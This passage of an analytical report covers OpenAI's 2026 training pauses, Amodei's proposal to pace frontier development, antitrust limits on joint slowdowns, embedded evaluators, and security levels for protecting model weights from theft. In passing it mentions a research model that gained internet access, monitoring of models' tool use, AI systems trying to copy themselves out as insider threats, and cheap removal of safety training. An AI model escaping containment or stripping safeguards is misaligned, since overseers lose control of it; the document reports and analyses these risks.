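The statement is good evidence of how the race feels from inside, since so many people on competing teams described it the same way. It is weaker evidence that no company could slow down alone, because a company that offers to slow down only if everyone else does gets credit for caution without giving anything up. Garekar reports that David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, made this complaint in September, when he told the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

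OpenAI had already slowed down without anyone's permission. On August 7 it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model in development. At that level a model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns* describes this as one of the first times a developer publicly held back a model's development over security.

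OpenAI gave more detail on August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. Many other jobs were waiting until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems. The company wrote that the work had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

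That post also gives one of the few public figures for the resources a safety measure uses. OpenAI now has software monitor its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or testing, and estimates that this takes about 20% as much computing power as running the models themselves. A rival that skipped the monitoring could run about a fifth more work on the same chips, and computing power is what the companies most need for the race. This supports the precipice model's assumption that safety slows a developer down.

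On September 20 OpenAI again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It resumed on October 1. During the pause OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In November it wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now ran frontier training without live internet access and that its new requirements "slow the pace of model releases".

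The two pauses total about 25 days, a long time in a field where the three leading companies released their flagship models within eight days of each other in November. OpenAI still stayed in the race, and its GPT-6.2 Astra was one of those three models. In the simplest version of the race, each developer does best to hurry whatever the others do, so OpenAI would not have paused.

### A proposal to slow down together

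By early September, leaders at several companies were saying they could not safely slow the AI race on their own, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that racing ahead whatever the consequences "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes".

On September 12, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thought that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could neither act on their own nor deceive anyone to any great extent. Trying to learn about the dangers from them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in instructive ways, so researchers could use the extra time. Amodei proposed three steps:

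1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access like that of an employee, so that they can check its training as well as its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to this step whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei thought some of this would need government support, because of antitrust law.
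3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, taking care over how to verify it.

The second step could be a set of checkpoints. For example, a company whose model could exploit software flaws at a certain success rate would have to pass agreed safety tests before developing it further.

Amodei hoped that slowing down would gain "an extra year or two" before models became critically dangerous. But he would let democracies slow down only as far as their lead allows, so the second step could gain at most six to nine months. For more time, they would need an agreement with China or a much longer lead, and he called for tighter controls on chips, distillation and theft to lengthen the lead.

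Rivals agreed within hours. Altman wrote that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the proposal, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated he agreed. Trump rejected it. He called the fear of AI taking over the world a "hoax" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. Sacks suspected "regulatory capture", meaning that the leaders wanted rules to hobble newer competitors. Such motives are common in business, but they fit the second step better than the first, because the first puts an extra burden on the company that proposed it.

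Chinese officials and state media objected mainly to the part of the proposal about staying ahead of China. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that *China Daily* compared the proposal to a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Beijing had reason to object, because the plan asked China to join an agreement while denying it the chips to compete.

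### Whether companies may agree to slow down

On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI (the maker of Grok) and Google in a federal court in Northern California. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make the subscriptions worth less. Their lead attorney, Nick Rowley, also argued that leaving AI safety to private agreements among the most powerful companies "could kill us all" (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

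The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself. They call a joint slowdown a "shortcut" and cite the employees' July statement as a sign that the companies had begun to coordinate months earlier, according to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They also do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

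The suit may fail for lack of an agreement, because the executives publicly endorsed a proposal but announced no limit on their speed. An actual agreement to slow down would be more vulnerable in court. American courts treat some deals between competitors, including deals to restrict output, as illegal without weighing their costs and benefits, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. A court could see a promise to develop AI more slowly as a restriction of output. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society had argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to accept safety as a defence.

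Companies would be safer if they paid for safety research together and set their timetables separately, though the existing legal protection for joint research covers only part of what they might want to do. Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. Altman welcomed the idea of federal rules but did not think the companies needed to wait for an exemption before starting.

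Antitrust law adds to the pressure that the July signatories described, because an agreement between companies to stop racing might be illegal. Companies could in principle pace themselves in the way that Fudenberg and Koh model without signing an agreement. But they would still have to learn a good deal about each other's progress, and exchanging that information may itself look like collusion.

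### Evaluators inside the companies

On September 29, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers of control: monitoring of models in training and use, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. None of these layers limits how fast a company may improve its models. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump called the accord morally binding and said the companies should police themselves.

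Soon afterwards, on October 15, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access like that of its own employees. Its other evaluators get less access. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in the METR staff's reports but cannot veto them. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

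Amodei regards this kind of imitation as a "race to the top". In his November essay he accepts that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom, but argues that it also spreads good practice. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible policy, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the policy. The evaluators are the best example so far. About two months after one company promised to bring them in, its main rival had a working arrangement, though no law required it.

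Admitting outside evaluators slows a company very little. A limit on training would be a harder test of whether rivals copy safety measures, and none has copied one yet. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company that stays in front to pull others towards better safety practices also pulls them towards superintelligence. He considers even Anthropic's standards far too low, which would make this a bad trade. Amodei acknowledges the tension and accepts that a company can also set an example from second place, though a less powerful one.

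Evaluators may matter most if companies ever agree to slow down, because those with inside access could confirm that a rival had stopped a training run. They could do so without giving either company the other's secrets, so this may also be the safest way around the antitrust problem.

### What else slowed or hurried the companies

Some of the reasons companies shorten tests would exist without any rivals, and companies don't always pause out of conscience. Monitoring costs money, and a company with no competitors might still skimp on it to increase its profits. A company may also test too little because nobody knows how much is enough.

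Companies have selfish reasons for caution too. Sacks pointed out that they face "massive product-liability exposure" if their models enable a damaging cyberattack. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public in September, and Business Day notes that each new capability helps to justify a high price. A second public breach would presumably have made that price harder to justify. In models of the race, competition becomes safer if whoever causes a disaster suffers more than everyone else. That is much more likely with a moderate accident, such as the one in July, than with human extinction. So the pauses may show that companies are careful about accidents that would hurt them more than others, but not how they would treat a danger that everyone would share.

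The government also holds models back. In June 2026 the White House banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for a couple of weeks because it feared users could bypass the models' safeguards. It had to use export control law, since the United States has no safety law written for AI.

A company can delay a release without delaying development. Holding back Mythos Preview in the spring cost Anthropic revenue but did not necessarily slow its progress, because its own staff could still use the model. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. OpenAI's decisions in August went further because they delayed training.

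OpenAI's decision on Astra is the most telling, since Astra had played no part in the July attacks and OpenAI was acting on its own test results. A rule it had written more than a year earlier required it to slow down, and it did, though it could have argued that the evidence was too uncertain. But it decided this less than three weeks after disclosing the breach, when ignoring its own framework would have been unusually embarrassing.

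## Protecting model weights from theft

OpenAI could hold back Astra in August at little risk to its lead because, as far as anyone knows, nobody else had the model. If someone had stolen its weights, they could have kept developing it while OpenAI waited for its safeguards, and the delay would have helped them catch up.

A national lead is just as vulnerable to theft. The best Chinese models are six to nine months behind because Chinese developers take that long to build comparable ones. Copying a finished model could take days, and a thief might even get it before the public does. A spy who stole the weights of Mythos in March 2026 would have had the model about three months before Anthropic's customers.

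### What a thief gets

Stealing a model's weights saves the cost of training it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run a stolen model, a thief needs only chips and knowledge of its architecture (how its layers fit together), which the thief might work out from the weights file.

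Removing a model's safeguards can also be cheap. Ladish (2024), who had worked on security at Anthropic, described in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* how his research group undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars.

A Chinese thief would still be short of chips, so it could run far fewer copies of the model than its American owner. That might not matter much for finding flaws in an enemy's software, which takes relatively few copies, but it would matter a great deal for automating offices across the country. Theft would therefore do more to close a gap in cyber operations than a gap in the use of AI across the economy.

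The thief would also lack the next model. After eight months, the stolen copy would be about as far behind the leading models as Chinese models are now, unless the thief stole again or used the copy to help build a successor. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) worry most about a thief using the copy to help build a successor. They expect the strongest defences to matter most for a company close to automating its own research, because its models will then be worth more as researchers than as products. The thief would still need chips and algorithmic insights to build the successor, and the weights reveal only some of those insights.

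### Five kinds of attacker

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier companies and government specialists, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. Many are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting a software flaw or tricking an employee into giving up a password. Others include bribery, extortion, getting a spy hired, tampering with a supplier's product, picking up signals that leak from equipment, armed break-ins and military takeover. Attackers have used the great majority of these methods against real targets. An attacker needs only one method to work, so excellent software security doesn't protect a company from a spy on its staff.

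The study sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and sets a security level for each. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, uses the same classes and levels.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Their resources for one operation | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multi-factor log-ins, regular software updates |
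| SL2 | Professional hackers after easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disloyal employees | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but already have access | Few people with access, software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of defence |
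| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The attacker's budget grows a thousandfold between SL3 and SL5, and at SL4 and above the attacker also has government help, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications.

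Multiple layers of security matter because any one of them may fail. An attacker with an even chance of getting through each layer would get through two layers a quarter of the time but eight only about once in 250 attempts. That assumes the layers are independent, which is hard to arrange because one senior engineer may hold credentials for several.

Model weights are large files, so limiting how fast data can leave the hardware slows their theft. If a model's weights take up two terabytes and the hardware lets out one megabyte a second, copying them would take about 23 days, which gives the company time to notice. Anthropic announced an early version of this defence in May 2025. Experts disagreed sharply about the approach. Some called it an incredibly useful tool that legitimate users would hardly notice, while others thought it would be ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate work.

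They also disagreed about the higher levels as a whole. Some thought SL3 was enough to stop any attacker, and others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top state that had made a company its priority. The most capable states can mount more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 is meant to stop, but only a handful of the kind that calls for SL5. Whether a company needs SL5 therefore depends on how much a rival government wants its models. Anyone who believes, as Bessent does, that nothing else would matter if China won the AI race should expect American AI companies to be among Beijing's top targets.

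In 2024 RAND concluded that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible", partly because companies sell access to their models over the internet, and no standard product can protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state.

### What takes years to build

Thiergart and colleagues work for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that brings together security specialists from AI companies, data-centre operators and government. Their first draft of the SL5 standard, from March 2026, mainly covers measures that a company can't add quickly. They want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to make the switch within six months of deciding to.

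Under the standard, a company would do its research, train its models and use them internally on a network with no connection to the outside world. Within that network, only machines in a "weight enclave" could handle the weights directly. Each enclave would be in a single building and would run only code that had passed tests and carried a cryptographic signature, so researchers couldn't type in a few lines of code to try something out. If they needed to move out more data than the physical limit on outgoing data allowed, they would have to carry it on an encrypted drive.

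The slowest items are buildings, chips and people:

- **Buildings.** The rooms need shielding that stops radio signals from leaking out, pairs of interlocking doors, and at least two people with the highest clearance present at all times. Companies have to plan most of this before construction.
- **Chips.** An attacker who controls the computer around an AI chip should still be unable to read the weights inside it. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend partly on a separate processor for this protection, and commercial designs don't try to stop physical attacks. Chip makers take years to add such features, so developers have to ask for them now.
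- **People.** The standard sorts staff into five levels of access, with closer vetting and monitoring at each. A company has to build up the teams and legal procedures to do this, and may still be unable to match a government's background checks.

Developers may be most reluctant to accept the rule that an enclave must stay in one building. Training runs spread across several data centres constantly exchange large amounts of data between them, and Thiergart and colleagues admit that the rule might make such training infeasible. They aren't sure whether long-distance links can ever be safe from a top intelligence agency, even with encryption devices from two suppliers. They also know of no reliable way to detect training data that an enemy has poisoned.

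The network covers development and internal use, but not sales to the public, so a company could protect a model this well only while it kept the model to itself. This might suit a company that used its best model mainly for research, but one that needed revenue from the model would have to put the weights on less secure machines.

### Ideas are harder to lock up

A thief who wants to build his own models would rather have the methods for building them than the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite evidence that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, roughly a threefold gain each year. For a developer whose methods were a year out of date, stealing the current ones would be like tripling its supply of chips. If the whole Chinese industry were a year behind and stole the current methods, the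 American advantage in computing power would in effect shrink from 16 to one to about five to one, until the Americans found better methods.

Almost anyone with a few suitable computers can use a stolen model, whereas stolen methods are useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply them. Methods are harder to protect, though, because one may fit in a sentence. Participants in RAND's workshop said that even the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. Limits on how fast data can leave would not prevent such a leak. Methods also spread through code, documents, slides and chat messages, and most engineers need to know some of them to do their jobs.

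The study lists 44 ways to steal insights, including six that the earlier study of weights did not cover. Several involve people talking or being careless, for example when a former employee passes on what they know or a stranger draws a researcher into conversation. The 20 experts consulted for the study worried most about human sources. They also thought even amateurs could succeed with several methods, because these depend more on the company's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

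The main defence is to divide the secrets so that nobody knows them all. At the second security level, teams share sensitive work only with those who need it. By the fourth, computer systems enforce the divisions, and staff face restrictions on foreign travel, remote work and social media. At the fifth, staff do all their work on the secrets at approved sites, where they may also live, and nobody belongs to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. But AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas, and these divisions are designed to keep those ideas apart. Most of the experts accepted that strong protection against states was necessary and would be very costly, but they disagreed about whether a given company's secrets were worth it.

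### How secure the companies are

Almost every leading developer promises to protect its model weights. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found measures to do so in 11 companies' policies, and thresholds for dangerous capabilities in nine.

The companies publish much less about what they have achieved. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a critical review from 2025, examined their statements. Google DeepMind said it had reached SL2, which the reviewer believed but considered inadequate. OpenAI said it had sufficiently reduced the risks without saying which attackers it could stop, and the reviewer guessed it was slightly above SL2. xAI said its security could keep out a motivated non-state attacker. Anthropic had promised protection against most non-state attackers, but it excluded some insiders from that standard just before it took effect.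 The reviewer presumed that Anthropic could not have met the original standard.

In February 2024, Ladish guessed that most companies were between SL2 and SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, published in 2026, puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3. The companies may have improved by about half a level in two years, but different people made these estimates without being able to inspect the companies' systems.

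AI companies' security targets may also be too low. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommended roughly SL4 for AI that could fully automate AI research, whereas Thiergart and colleagues designed SL5 for the same situation. AI was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development by itself in August 2026, so companies may need that protection before 2028.

### What thieves are known to have taken

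No foreign government is publicly confirmed to have stolen a frontier model's weights. RAND counts one or arguably two cases of one of the most capable models of its time leaking irreversibly. In 2023 someone posted Meta's first Llama model online after the company had shared it with researchers, and in early 2024 a model from the French company Mistral leaked through an early customer. Neither leak required a sophisticated attack, because the companies had already given the weights to outsiders.

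Other intruders have learned about a model, or used one, without stealing its weights. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and learned about the company's technology. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day its limited release began (*Closing the AI Security Gap*). The group could use a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release to the public, but only until the company cut off that access.

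The best-documented theft concerns technology for training models. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he was discussing a senior job with one Chinese start-up by June 2022, and he later founded another. While he was in China, he once had an intern use his badge to make it look as if he was at the office.

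In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew his actions would benefit the Chinese government. On September 1 the judge sentenced him to a day less than 12 months in prison, more than the standard range of up to six months.

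The government is appealing the dismissal. In October the State Department sanctioned Ding's company, a start-up programme that had invested in it, and three related firms. Beijing called the sanctions egregious and said China's achievements in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

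The case shows that an employee of a company with strong security could copy files for nearly a year. It doesn't show that the Chinese state directed him. The sentence also suggests that the law is a weak deterrent, since a competitor might gain far more from the files than one engineer loses by spending a year in prison.

On September 30, 2026, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for details of every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to get at their weights, and of their defences. Alper, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters report, quotes his warning that a theft by China could wipe out the American lead with a single click. Neither the companies nor the Chinese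 embassy replied immediately to her questions. (In the same week Khanna wrote separately to DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, but those letters, according to IANS's *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks*, asked about superintelligence and kill switches.)

### Why the lack of known thefts proves little

Khanna had to ask because the public record is a poor guide to whether model weights have been stolen. Skilled intruders usually stay inside a network for years before anyone finds them, and many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of serious state attacks they knew of had never become public. Ladish adds that most of the targets on leaked National Security Agency lists never appeared in any public report of an attack. If each theft of weights had a one in ten chance of becoming public, the chance that five thefts would all stay secret would be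 about 59%.

Chinese companies would probably not still be six to nine months behind if they had the weights of the best American models, which is some evidence that they have not benefited from a large theft. American officials complain mostly about distillation, and a November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. But an intelligence agency that had stolen a model to use for hacking would have good reason not to share it with companies whose products might reveal the theft.

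Past thefts of other secrets are a reason for pessimism. The United States spent more than $50 billion on the intellectual property behind its F-35 fighter, but according to Ladish, Chinese hackers took many of the designs by first breaking into less secure contractors. AI companies also depend on many suppliers, including cloud providers, chip makers and contractors like the one involved in the Mythos incident.

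### Who gains from security

A company gets only part of the benefit of protecting its weights. Suppose that $3 billion of extra security would cut the chance of a foreign government stealing a model from 30% to 10%. If a theft would cost the company $5 billion and the rest of the country $45 billion, the security is worth $10 billion to the country as a whole but only $1 billion to the company. A company that considers only its own losses won't spend the $3 billion.

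A company may bear the smallest share of the harm from the most dangerous thefts. A commercial rival that sold a copied model would take the company's customers, so the company has good reason to stop industrial spies. An intelligence agency that kept the model secret and used it for hacking might not take any customers. Companies therefore have a strong commercial incentive to reach SL3 and a much weaker one to reach SL5.

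Competition makes this worse, because security takes time as well as money. At SL4 and SL5, researchers have to wait for approvals, work in isolated rooms and do without convenient software. Ladish guessed that SL5 might take a third of an AI company's budget, though he stressed that this was a rough estimate. A company that spent that much while its rivals didn't would probably fall behind. He concluded that companies on their own might reach SL3 or even SL4, but were very unlikely to reach SL5.

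Competition also gives the leader a reason to protect its model weights, since theft can erase its lead and any safety benefit that comes from it. In the precipice model with enmity at 0.5, a theft that halved the leader's gap from 0.2 to 0.1 would raise the chance of disaster from 60% to 80%. Anthropic promises to delay dangerous development only while it leads the race, so a theft could end that commitment.

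A thief would probably be less careful with a model than the company that built it. Plans for keeping advanced AI under control depend on patient work by the people running it, and Ladish expects a group desperate enough to steal a model to skip much of that work. Spending on security can therefore improve safety too, even if the company's own model is perfectly safe.

The two kinds of spending overlap in another way. Thiergart and colleagues treat an AI system that tries to copy itself out of a company as a kind of insider threat. They expect much of their design to work against it, although their first draft has no measures specifically for that danger. OpenAI cut live internet access from its frontier training this autumn to contain its own models. An isolated network is also harder for a thief to get into, so companies that had not tightened security for fear of spies may do so for fear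 of losing control of their models.

### Help from the state

If the country gets most of the benefit, it makes sense for the government to bear some of the cost. It could also provide things that no company can buy, such as warnings from intelligence agencies and full background checks. Both RAND studies conclude that the highest levels of security will probably require government help. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies first report their defences to the government, then face stricter requirements as AI becomes more dangerous. A rule that applied to every American developer would keep the careful ones from falling behind their domestic rivals, though it would still slow all of them relative to China.

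Companies can do some of this without a law. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, lets competitors work together on security. The House committee's November report recommends sharing more information about threats.

Government help with security has its own dangers. The government isn't always good at keeping secrets, and Chinese hackers once stole 22 million records from the agency that held security-clearance files. A company whose staff needed government clearances would also find it harder to refuse the government's demands. If Anthropic's staff had needed clearances during the dispute over Claude, the Pentagon could have threatened to withdraw them as well as the company's contracts.

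Strict vetting could also drive away researchers who keep the United States ahead in AI. More than a third of its top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, and ordinary security clearances normally require citizenship. In 1950 the United States revoked the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a leading rocket scientist who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, on suspicion of communism. It deported him to China in 1955, and he went on to lead China's missile programme. If American companies treated researchers as suspects because of their origin, they might lose more know-how through departures than through spying.

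### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

The other objection is that measures that keep spies out of a company may also keep out anyone who might notice the company doing something dangerous. Fewer people would know what its best models could do. Employees who needed permission to publish would find it harder to warn the public, and a small group could more easily hide plans to misuse the technology. The safeguards against coups that Davidson and his colleagues propose depend on telling several independent bodies about a model's abilities.

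The objection is much weaker for weights than for methods. An evaluator can query a model inside the secure network and publish the findings without having a copy of the weights, and METR's staff already work with Anthropic's models in roughly this way. SL5 would slow this work, since outsiders would have to pass the same checks as employees and travel to a secure site, but it wouldn't prevent it. A company could also describe a model's abilities in detail without making the weights any easier to steal.

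Protecting methods means controlling what people say, so it interferes far more with criticism, whistleblowing and the sharing of safety research than protecting weights does. A company can protect the two to different degrees, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of one that aims for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights. They also want companies at level 2 to protect whistleblowers. Such a company would accept that some of its methods will leak, as they do now through papers and departing staff, and would spend most of its effort on protecting the weights, which give a thief a working model at once.
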